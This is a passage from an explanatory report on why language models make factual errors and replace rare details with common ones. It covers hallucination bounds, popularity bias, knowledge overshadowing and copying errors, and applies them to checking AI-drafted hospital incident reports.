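- The training text contains no errors. It may contain "I don't know", which always counts as a valid answer.
- Questions come up as often in use as they did in training.

Under these assumptions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

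error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The *singleton rate*, s, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration* by comparing how much probability the model and the training text give to the answers the model rates as likely. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

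In the researchers' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With a million examples, the minimum drops to about 8%, so the simple 20% estimate needs a large training set.

Counting the facts that appear only once helps estimate how many facts the model has never seen, even though the model could memorise the ones it saw once. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this estimate. So if a fifth of the birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of later questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. For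 those people, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly. It could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but δ would be large if it did so much more often than its training text does.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 5,000 film records and varied how often the records repeated. The models generated more false records when more of the training records appeared only once. Giving extra weight to some training records made the models less well calibrated but reduced the number of false records.

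Developers train commercial models further after pretraining, which can change their calibration, so the theorem does not make errors inevitable in the finished model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Real models often guess instead. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

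Inconsistent answers to the same question are a useful warning sign. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice, and withheld the answer when the same model judged its two answers inconsistent. Their scores imply that this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20%, and its right answers from 37% to 34%.

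Losing a few right answers is reasonable for a safety record. But about 37% of the answers Claude Opus 4.5 still gave were wrong, so two matching answers are not enough to verify a fact.

### Whether the wrong answer is a common one

The theorem sets a minimum error rate for a pretrained model, but it has no bearing on whether the wrong answers are common ones. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes a learner whose error rate is close to that minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen and, for any other question, guesses among the possible answers with equal probability. Its wrong birthdays would be no more likely to fall on 1 January than on 17 March. One of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses was 1 January, but three guesses are far too few to show a bias towards that date.

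Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six older models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), roughly 40–70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the subject. For the other five models, the ranges were 44–64% on films and songs and 69–79% on birthplaces.

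These figures should be compared with what chance alone would give. If right and wrong answers came from the same pool and popularity played no part, the wrong answer would be the more popular one about half the time. But models tend to miss questions that have less popular answers. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the right city had a median popularity of 75, compared with 132 when it got the birthplace right. If the right answers to missed questions are less popular than 60% of the pool on average, a name picked at random from the pool would be more popular than the right answer 60% of the time, even with no preference for popular names.

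Ni and colleagues don't report a chance baseline, so the results for films and songs are not good evidence that models prefer popular names. The wrong film directors ChatGPT named were less popular than the right ones, with a median popularity of 5 compared with 21.

The birthplace results are more convincing. ChatGPT's wrong cities had a median popularity of 186, against 75 for the correct ones. It also repeated the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with 79% for film directors. We would expect this if a model falls back on well-known cities when it doesn't know a player's birthplace. Many players do come from large cities, so these guesses may be sensible, but they would still be frequency swaps in a player's record.

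For a cleaner comparison, Abdallah and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct option was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one very popular name and two unpopular ones. On average, the models chose the popular name 34% of the time, the correct option 11%, and the two unpopular names the remaining 55%, or 27.5% each. The models therefore favoured the popular name only modestly over each unpopular one, and they chose an unpopular name more often overall.

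The same researchers argue that popular options can mislead a model even when it knows the answer. Five models answered questions without any options. When the questions they got right were asked again as multiple choice, with every wrong option more popular than the right one, they scored only 52%. However, the researchers don't give a score for the same questions with unpopular wrong options, so the switch to multiple choice may explain some of the drop.

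A model's confidence helps little in finding these errors. In Ni and colleagues' tests, models gave their wrong answers an average probability of 0.765. The number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer was a better signal. This count alone separated right from wrong answers with 88% accuracy for films and 87% for songs, but only 62% for players' birthplaces, where few articles mention both the player and the city.

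A reviewer can do something similar by searching for the pump model and the supposed recall together. Finding nothing is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove the addition false, because true rare facts also appear in few documents. A page that mentions both doesn't confirm the recall either. For example, a film's producer appears alongside its title, and a model can give the producer's name when asked for the director. This is close to *overshadowing*, in which a common association suppresses a rarer one.

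### Unfamiliar names for familiar things

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored because the question uses a less familiar name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 14,672 facts. They asked about each fact using the title of the entity's Wikipedia article and at least one other name.

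Changing only the name often changed whether the answer was right. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also answered "actor" for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when one letter of his surname was wrong. "Actor" may be a common substitute, but the researchers chose these examples as illustrations and did not test whether wrong answers tended to be common ones.

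Small spelling differences, such as missing accents or punctuation, changed the answers least often. Aliases and abbreviations changed them more often, and initialisms (NYT for *The New York Times*) were especially difficult. Sometimes the less formal name worked better. Pythia-12B got the sport of the footballer José García Castro wrong when given his full name but right when given his nickname, Pepillo II. Accuracy was related both to how often the name used in the question appeared in training text and to how often the entity appeared there under any of its names.

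The name seems to matter more than the rest of the question. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording their questions. Pan and colleagues found almost no difference from replacing the subject's name with a description, such as "the Albanian-born Roman Catholic nun" who won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Most readers would recognize Mother Teresa from that description, but a ward's abbreviation for a pump may appear nowhere in the training text.

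Incident reports often identify devices by stock numbers, local abbreviations or old brand names. To check anything the system has added about a device, a reviewer should first find the device's full official name on the label or in the equipment register, then search under both that name and the one in the report.

### When to forbid additions from memory

If people will act on a record or use it as evidence, the drafting system should not add any name, number, date or earlier event that the source documents don't contain. This applies even when the model is usually right, because each added detail raises the chance that the record contains an error. Suppose each detail has a five in six chance of being correct, which is close to Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts with thinking enabled. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four added details in a report are correct is only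 48%.

General background can be an exception. Many sources explain that fomepizole treats antifreeze poisoning, and models make fewer mistakes about facts that their training text repeats often. A sentence like this can stay if the draft marks it as an addition and a qualified person checks it. The exception should not cover claims about this pump, its maker or its past failures, however confident or specific they sound.

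The model's memory can still be useful outside the record. A real recall would matter to the investigation, so the system could write "Has the manufacturer recalled this pump model for battery faults?" in a separate note. The question should leave out the year and the maker's name unless they come from the file, because a wrong detail could misdirect the search. The safety officer can then check the regulator's recall notices, or the system can search them if it has access. If there is a relevant notice, the officer should add it to the file and cite it in the report. Otherwise, the report should leave the recall out.

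## Recognising a common association that displaces a rare one

A model can have the right detail, in its memory or in the text it was given, and still write a more common one. For example, a nurse reports in a transcript that a pump's battery had swollen and cracked its casing, but the model writes in its draft that the battery had run down. The model could probably explain what a swollen battery is. But far more pumps stop because of flat batteries, and reports of the two faults share most of their wording.

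GPT-4o made a similar mistake with Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a living cat sits in a sealed box with a device that has an even chance of killing it. When researchers asked how likely the cat was to be alive if it was already dead when put in the box, GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. When a longer question listed the dead cat among the box's other contents, it answered 50%, which is right only for the original experiment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give this example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* and try to predict such errors from the training data.

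### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Overshadowing involves two groups of training statements that share most of their wording. Suppose a maintenance log contains many entries like the first of these and a few like the second:

> The pump stopped because its battery had drained. Action: recharge.

> The pump stopped because its battery had swollen. Action: replace.

Two sentences begin "The pump stopped because its battery had", but one ends with "drained" and the other with "swollen", and each ending calls for a different action. Overshadowing occurs when the model is given "swollen" and still outputs "recharge", the action for "drained".

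Zhang and colleagues relate the error to three quantities:

- *Relative popularity*, P, is the number of statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. If the log has 100 drained batteries and 2 swollen ones, P is 50.
- *Relative length*, L, compares the shared wording with the rare distinguishing words. It is the length of both together divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. Counting words instead of tokens, "swollen" gives (7 + 1)/1 = 8, while "swollen and cracked the casing" gives (7 + 5)/5 = 2.4.
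- *Model size*, S, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

One measure of this error is the *relative hallucination rate*, R. It is the probability that the model gives the common answer when the rare one is right, divided by the probability that it does so when the common one is right. If the model answers "recharge" for 45% of swollen batteries and 90% of drained ones, R is 0.5. The swap rate in this example is 45%, so R and the swap rate are not interchangeable.

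The law for popularity is:

R(P) = α log(P/Pc)

Here α sets how steeply R rises, and Pc is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. Length and size follow the same formula with their own constants. Take illustrative values of α = 0.25 and Pc = 0.5, with logarithms to base 10:

- at P = 5, R = 0.25 × log(10) = 0.25
- at P = 50, R = 0.25 × log(100) = 0.50

Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. Raising P from 50 to 100 would add only 0.075, so a modest change in the balance of the training data makes little difference. The linear relationship also can't continue indefinitely. With these constants, R reaches 1 at P = 5,000, where the model answers "recharge" as often for swollen batteries as for drained ones.

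The researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens, so that meaning could not favour one answer. They set the ratio P to 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, with 100 sets of statements at each value, and kept length and model size fixed. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of P. Every training statement was correct, so removing false statements would not prevent this kind of error.

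They then trained existing models further on invented facts in ordinary English, and used the lines from the random-token experiments to predict R. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true value, so a typical prediction for a true R of 0.50 would be 0.46 or 0.54. In one set of training examples, five events had taken place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the model tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event.

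Nobody can use the law to forecast errors in a particular hospital's records, because that would require knowing P for each kind of incident. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely is still an unsolved problem. Their highest ratio was also 100 to 1, a tenth of the odds the first section assumed for omeprazole over fomepizole. The law is more useful for spotting risky passages, where a long stretch of routine wording contains a word or two of unusual detail. The researchers also propose a decoding method, CoDA, that gives such words more weight.

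### Frequency as a learned shortcut

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a related bias in how models draw conclusions. The researchers asked three models whether one statement implied another. The models were more likely to answer yes when the first statement used rarer wording than the second, which the researchers call *relative frequency bias*. This shortcut often works because rarer words tend to be more specific. For example, sprinting is a way of running, so anyone who sprints also runs.

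To separate the shortcut from real understanding, the researchers paired each conclusion with a random starting statement, so the right answer was almost always no. They also replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer yes when the starting statement was rarer than the conclusion.

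These models are old, but the finding is a reason for caution when one model checks another's draft. "The battery had failed" and "the battery had run down" are both more common wordings than "the battery had swollen", but only the first follows from it. A checker with this bias might accept both as following from it.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how a frequency shortcut forms. They trained small models of 163 million parameters and tested them repeatedly during training with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At first, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. This tendency peaked at about step 200 and faded by step 1,000. The models then favoured either the first or the last country named in the question. They learned to compare areas only if the training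 text contained enough examples of correct comparisons.

The researchers then changed the training text so that every country appeared about equally often, which made the frequency phase much weaker. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation in a finished model, although choosing different passages also changed what the text was about. With ordinary, uneven text, the models came to rely less on frequency, but even late in training they were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

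The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 32B, an open model trained on natural text. At its earliest public checkpoint, name frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the pattern did not just reflect early knowledge of the answers.

### Whether larger models overshadow more

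Zhang and colleagues also found that R rose with model size across models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so lose rare distinctions. But the models came from several families, including Pythia, Mistral and Llama, which differ in more than size. The training text was also only about 20 million tokens, which is tiny for a model with billions of parameters.

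Evidence from larger models is mixed. McKenna and colleagues found a stronger frequency bias in PaLM-540B than in LLaMA-65B, which fits the claim, but the two models come from different developers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, provide better evidence, most of which supports the opposite conclusion. They asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of items, such as two rivers, and separately asked for each river's length. Models of every size sometimes named one river as longer but gave a greater length for the other. Popularity also influenced models of every size, and accuracy was about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the larger item was also the more popular one. But the 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their own figures when those figures were accurate,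 while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, only the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 learned to compare countries' areas.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the preference for walking in seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and found that it did not rise steadily with size. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash. But it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so its right answer is not good evidence that it had taken the car into account.

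The size effect may still be real when everything else is equal. In practice, larger models also get more data and further training, so a buyer has no reason to choose a small model to avoid overshadowing. Leading models are also susceptible. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 questions that each contained a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions. The researchers had kept questions that made a strong model fail, so everyday failure rates should be much lower.

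### When a model knows the fact but does not use it

The scientist questions from Hu and colleagues, described in the first section, belong to a benchmark called TrapQA. In each question, one fact rules out one of the two scientists. One question describes a physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics and offers Albert Einstein and Edward Witten as answers.

To find out whether the models lacked the necessary facts, the researchers asked about each scientist in a separate conversation, in this case whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. The table shows how five of the eight model settings, including the best and the worst, did when given only the names.

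| Model and setting | Error rate on all questions | Error rate when it got both facts right | Share of errors where it got both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

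In four of these five settings, more than half the errors came on questions where the model had both facts right. Some of those right answers could be guesses, because the fact questions were yes-or-no. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other at random will get both right about as often as it gets only one right. GPT-5.2 made 159 errors with both facts right and 133 with one right, so lucky guesses could account for most of the 159. For Gemini the numbers were 57 and 16, so such guesses can't account for most of the 57. The test shows that models sometimes fail to use facts they know, but the percentages in the last column are probably too high.

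When GPT-5.2 got only one of the two facts right, it chose the wrong scientist 46.0% of the time if it had missed the fact that ruled that scientist out, and 31.8% of the time if it had missed the fact about the right scientist. All eight settings showed the same pattern. All eight also answered the same ten questions wrong, so agreement between models does not rule out this kind of error.

TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions that include the information needed to answer them. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. The user asks what to give payroll. The right answer is a copy, so that the original can go to the agency, but a model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These figures should not be used to rank the models, because GPT and Claude helped to prepare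 these questions, and Gemini wrote the questions about scientists.

### Where the theory assumes its result

Hu and colleagues explain both sets of errors with a *key–task model*. A key is a cue in the question, and a task is what the model has learned to do with that cue. In the car-wash question, the key "50 metres" is linked to the task of choosing transport by distance, and the key "car wash" is linked to the task of working out what washing a car requires.

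Each key–task pair has a prior, π, based on how often the key appears in training and how often the task appears with it. The researchers call the more frequent pair the shortcut. Their theorem compares the answers that the two pairs lead to:

P(shortcut answer | question) / P(right answer | question) ≳ [π(shortcut pair) / π(right pair)] × [c(shortcut) / c(right)]

The symbol ≳ means "at least roughly", and c is the probability that a pair produces its own answer once the model has settled on it. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

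- Only the two pairs matter, and other possibilities have almost no weight.
- The question does not favour either key or either task.
- Each pair almost never produces the other's answer, and the shortcut produces its own answer at least as reliably as the right pair does.

Since the shortcut is the more frequent pair by definition, both ratios on the right are at least 1, and the shortcut answer wins.

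The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which sets the evidence factor to 1 in the first section's version of Bayes' rule and so leaves only the prior. But a question about washing a car favours driving, and a description of someone who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics favours Witten over Einstein. Assuming that the model gives this evidence no weight comes close to assuming the error that the researchers want to explain.

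The researchers acknowledge that the assumption fits only keys that rarely occur together in training. If the model has often seen both, it may have learned which one matters. In their more general version, the question can raise or lower the weight of each pair by up to a factor of B. The model then follows the shortcut if the shortcut's prior advantage exceeds B², provided the assumption about answers still holds. If B is 10, for example, the advantage must exceed 100 to 1. This version is more realistic, but the researchers measured neither B nor the training frequencies for the models they tested.

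Li and colleagues' experiment provides a way to check the assumption. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where walking is fine. If the need for the car had no effect on a model's answers, they would be the same for both trips. The model would choose driving to the car wash at every distance if that need alone determined the answer.

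The results fell in between. The car wash shifted each model towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which multiplied the odds of driving by between about 7 and 24,000, depending on the model. Six of the seven still preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the question favoured the right answer, but too weakly to outweigh the short distance. This fits the earlier account of a strong prior competing with evidence better than it fits the key–task model's assumption.

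### Why familiar subjects are not safe

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers a reason to check what a model writes about familiar subjects as well as obscure ones. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B about 12,293 facts and divided its wrong answers by whether they depended heavily on what the model had learned about the subject. They called those that did association-driven, as when a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him. To measure this dependence, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name inside the model and recorded how much the answer probabilities changed.

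| Llama-3-8B's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, association-driven | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, other | 94% | 34% |

The model was much more accurate on popular subjects, but association-driven mistakes made up about 29% of its errors on them, compared with about 1% on the least popular subjects. These mistakes were also harder to detect. Existing detection methods scored 0.48 to 0.69 on association-driven errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When trained to decline to answer, the model learned to do so 82% of the time on the other errors but only 33% on the association-driven ones.

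These results are compatible with overshadowing, because a familiar subject can have a rare detail. A pump used on thousands of wards may have hundreds of reports of flat batteries and only one of a burst battery. The pump's popularity would not help a model recall the burst battery, and might make it more likely to describe a flat one instead. But Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the wrong answers were more common than the right ones, so we can't assume that all the association-driven errors are frequency swaps.

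McKenna and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the names in their questions with random ones. GPT-3.5 recognised 66.5% of valid conclusions when the new names were rare, but only 55.3% when they were common. A reviewer should therefore look for unusual events involving familiar equipment, people and places, as well as for unfamiliar names.

### Asking for the fact alone, then in context

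A simple test can show whether a model had the right detail and lost it. It has three steps:

1. Give the model only the sentence that contains the detail and ask an open question, such as "What had happened to the battery?" If the detail should come from memory, ask without any documents.
2. In a new conversation, run the whole task with the documents and instructions that the system normally uses.
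3. Compare both answers with the source.

| Fact alone | Full task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The test found no error |
| Right | Common substitute | The model had the detail but did not use it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the sentence or could not recall the fact |
| Wrong | Right | The context helped, or one of the answers was luck |

Wu and colleagues used a similar method on models that had noticed an impossibility and gone along with the task anyway. When they removed the original task and asked again, the models could often supply the relevant common sense. A model can notice a problem and still go ahead, as GLM-5.1 did on 44.0% of all the questions. So if a system's reasoning includes "swollen", the reviewer still has to check the finished record.

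The second step should use the real instructions in full. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of the car-wash question on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When given only a short reasoning prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up test. When the same prompt was part of two longer prompts of the kind used in real products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. This was only one question, but it shows that testing outside the normal setting can be very misleading.

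Each step needs several runs, because a single right answer may be luck. It also helps to ask directly about the usual explanation, for example "Had the battery run down?", because models in TrapQA made more errors when they missed the fact that ruled out the wrong answer.

A model can also answer correctly because it habitually chooses the unusual or cautious option. Li and colleagues tested for this with 100 pairs of scenarios that differed in one small detail. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removed the need for a vehicle. When the hidden requirement was absent, ten models still chose the option that would have met it in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but wrong 18% of the time when it didn't.

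The nurse's report needs a second version, identical except that the battery had run down. If the system writes "run down" for both versions, it is probably favouring the usual event. The length of the file or the position of the sentence is unlikely to be the cause, because both are the same in the version it gets right. If it writes "swollen" for both, it has the opposite problem.

If another model grades the answers, it should be given only the question, the answer and the correct answer for that version. Li and colleagues gave one grader a description of the hidden requirement along with both versions of each scenario. Where the requirement no longer applied, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. A grader set up to look for a burst battery could likewise reject a correct answer about a flat one.

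The test depends on knowing what the source says, so it is suited to trialling a system or investigating a suspected error. When it reveals a swap, the reviewer should correct the record from the transcript or recording, because the model's answer to the isolated question could also be wrong.

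## Checking details that the source text already contains

Suppose the nurse types the incident note instead of dictating it, and spells "fomepizole" correctly. The drafting system only has to copy the word into the report. If the system still writes "omeprazole", the cause can't be a muffled recording, a bad scan or a gap in the model's memory. This is the most serious kind of frequency swap in a report, because readers assume that a system given the right text will reproduce it. It is also the easiest to prove, since anyone can check the note.

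### How a model copies

A language model copies text the same way it writes anything else, by predicting one token at a time. It has no copy-and-paste command that duplicates characters exactly.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could find the right token when copying a text. It could use position, looking up the 40th token of the original when writing the 40th token of the copy. It could also use context. After writing "the infusion pump giving", it would look for the same words in the note and write what follows them there, "fomepizole".

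The researchers trained small models to copy strings of zeros and ones, then examined which earlier tokens the models drew on at each step. The models worked partly by position and partly by context. The positional method became unreliable on strings longer than those in training, and the contextual method went wrong when the same short sequence appeared in several places.

Leading models have trouble with the same kinds of text. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to copy many long strings exactly, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones. In one test, the researchers filled a 1,000-token string with repeats of a short block and then altered some tokens at random. The models copied the string less accurately when more of the repeats were left intact. They also made mistakes when converting 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list, a task similar to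 a drafting system moving pump readings into a table.

The tests on two-symbol strings did not involve rarity, but the explanation suggests how the file itself could cause a swap. A maintenance log like the one in the previous section might have a hundred entries ending "because its battery had drained" and one ending "because its battery had swollen". A model that copies the odd entry by matching context will find "because its battery had" in 101 places, and "drained" follows in 100 of them. If it matches the wrong place, it will almost certainly write "drained". Wen and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason to give the system the entry for one incident instead of the whole log.

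### How close a copy comes to going wrong

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how narrowly a model avoids an error at each token. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score, called a logit. The *source margin* is the score of the correct next token minus the score of its strongest rival. It converts directly into odds:

P(correct token) / P(strongest rival) = e^margin

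A margin of 7 means the correct token is about 1,100 times as probable as its rival. At a margin of −0.2, the rival is slightly more probable, so greedy decoding picks it. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens had large margins. When the model wrote a wrong token within a passage, the correct one had typically scored only slightly below it. This fits the odds calculation in the first section.

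The text a model writes by mistake isn't always more common than the text it should have copied. In one example, a model copying a random access key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". "IPv" is probably more common, because it appears in the names of internet protocols.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the leading models in the study, reproduced the requested clauses of a contract exactly in only 56% of cases. This figure can't be used to estimate how often a model swaps a detail, because an answer also failed if the model stopped too early, ran on into the next clause or got the formatting wrong. Qwen3-8B's score on the same task rose from 16% to 96% after further training on it. That training probably taught the model mostly where a clause ends and how to lay out the answer, so few of the original failures are likely to have been wrong words.

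### Changing the answer in the document

To find out whether a model follows its source or its memory, researchers need cases where the two differ. Longpre and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such cases by *entity substitution*, which replaces the answer to a question in the source passage with another entity. For the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" in the passage to "Taiwan". A system then answers "Taiwan" if it follows the passage and "Germany" if it relies on memory.

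The replacement could be an entity of a similar type, another name for the same entity, an entity from the same collection of texts, or one chosen for its popularity. Choosing by popularity comes closest to testing whether a model replaces rare names with common ones, because the passage can contain a rare name where the model's memory holds a common one. Longpre and colleagues found that a system's reliance on memory depended on its size and type, the quality of the passages it had seen in training, and the kind of answer.

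Later researchers used the method to build test sets, such as NQ-Swap. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) describes one called NQ-SUB, in which a random entity replaces the right answer.

Entity substitution has two weaknesses as a test for report writing. First, *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that a replacement can break the grammar of the passage, which may lower a system's score for reasons unrelated to memory. Second, most substitutions produce a false statement. A model might reject "Taiwan", which contradicts a fact that appears in many documents, but still copy "fomepizole", which contradicts nothing and is only less expected than "omeprazole".

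*ClashEval* (2024) distinguishes correct documents from incorrect ones. It compares the answer a model gives from memory with the answer in the document, and records which one the model uses when it has both.

| Model | Document right, memory wrong: used memory | Document right, memory wrong: used neither | Document wrong, memory right: used document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
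| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 6.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 5.6% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 62.6% |

When the document was right, even the best two models gave a different answer about one time in ten. These were 2024 models, and the cases are harder than average because they include only questions the model got wrong without the document. The figures also don't show whether the models replaced the correct details with more common ones.

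The last column means something different for records than for question answering. Someone who wants the true answer is better off with a model that ignores a wrong document, but a report should state what the nurse wrote and raise any doubt separately. Claude Opus followed the wrong document only 31% of the time. A model has no sure way to tell whether an unlikely detail is a mistake, so training it to resist errors in documents could also lead it to "correct" rare details that are accurate.

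The odds calculation also predicts that a model will be less likely to reproduce a stated value the further it is from the value it would otherwise predict. If patients normally get 40 mg of a drug, the model should reproduce a recorded dose of 45 mg more often than one of 400 mg, given equally clear text. This would be a problem for incident reports, which need to record errors such as tenfold overdoses.

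### Tasks with only one right answer

People can disagree about which answer a model should give in entity substitution tests. *Embers of Autoregression* avoids this problem by using tasks with a fixed rule and one correct output. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely ones.

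The wrong answers can be fluent. One enciphered sentence said that something had not been planned from the beginning, and GPT-4 decoded it as a remark about not being ready for the apocalypse. The unusual part was the cipher, which moved each letter twelve places along the alphabet. The thirteen-place version is over 100 times more common in internet text, and GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly when it was written in that cipher.

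Improbable inputs caused less trouble than improbable outputs. When drafting, a model may therefore fail to write out a rare name that it can handle when answering a question about the note. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same general effects. They argue that unlikely text is harder for models to produce than likely text, not that models can't produce it.

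Models make similar errors with numbers. Given 29 letters to count, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that occurs much more often in text. How common a calculation is can also affect the answer. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when the rule was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and a model that can copy "29" from a note doesn't have to count. Still, if a report needs a total or a duration that the source doesn't state, ordinary software should calculate it.

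Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to observe the prior on its own. They treat a model's preference for one answer over another as a sum:

observed log odds = log odds from the prior + log odds from the evidence + noise

They then gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted them along the alphabet. Random letters contain no evidence for any of the 26 possible answers, so the middle term on the right is zero, leaving only the prior and noise. Every model favoured some answers over others, and the favoured answers differed between models. A hospital therefore can't assume that a new model will have the same default drugs and times as the one it replaces. Like the first section's version of Bayes' rule, the sum describes a model's output,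 not its inner workings.

### What reasoning has improved

Writing out intermediate steps helps with these tasks. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 25 versions of the cipher, one for each distance the letters can move. GPT-4 scored zero on most of them with a plain prompt, but its average rose to 32% when the prompt showed how to work through the message step by step.

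The reasoning model o1 did much better. McCoy and colleagues found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, so it decoded unlikely sentences about as well as GPT-4 had decoded likely ones. But the gap between likely and unlikely sentences was 45 percentage points for o1, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

o1 improved on earlier models more for unusual tasks than for unusual answers. Forming an acronym from the second letter of each word is much rarer than using the first letter, and the earlier models did markedly worse on some rare variants of this kind. o1 scored 99.9% and 100% on the two acronym tasks. A difference reappeared when the researchers made a task harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

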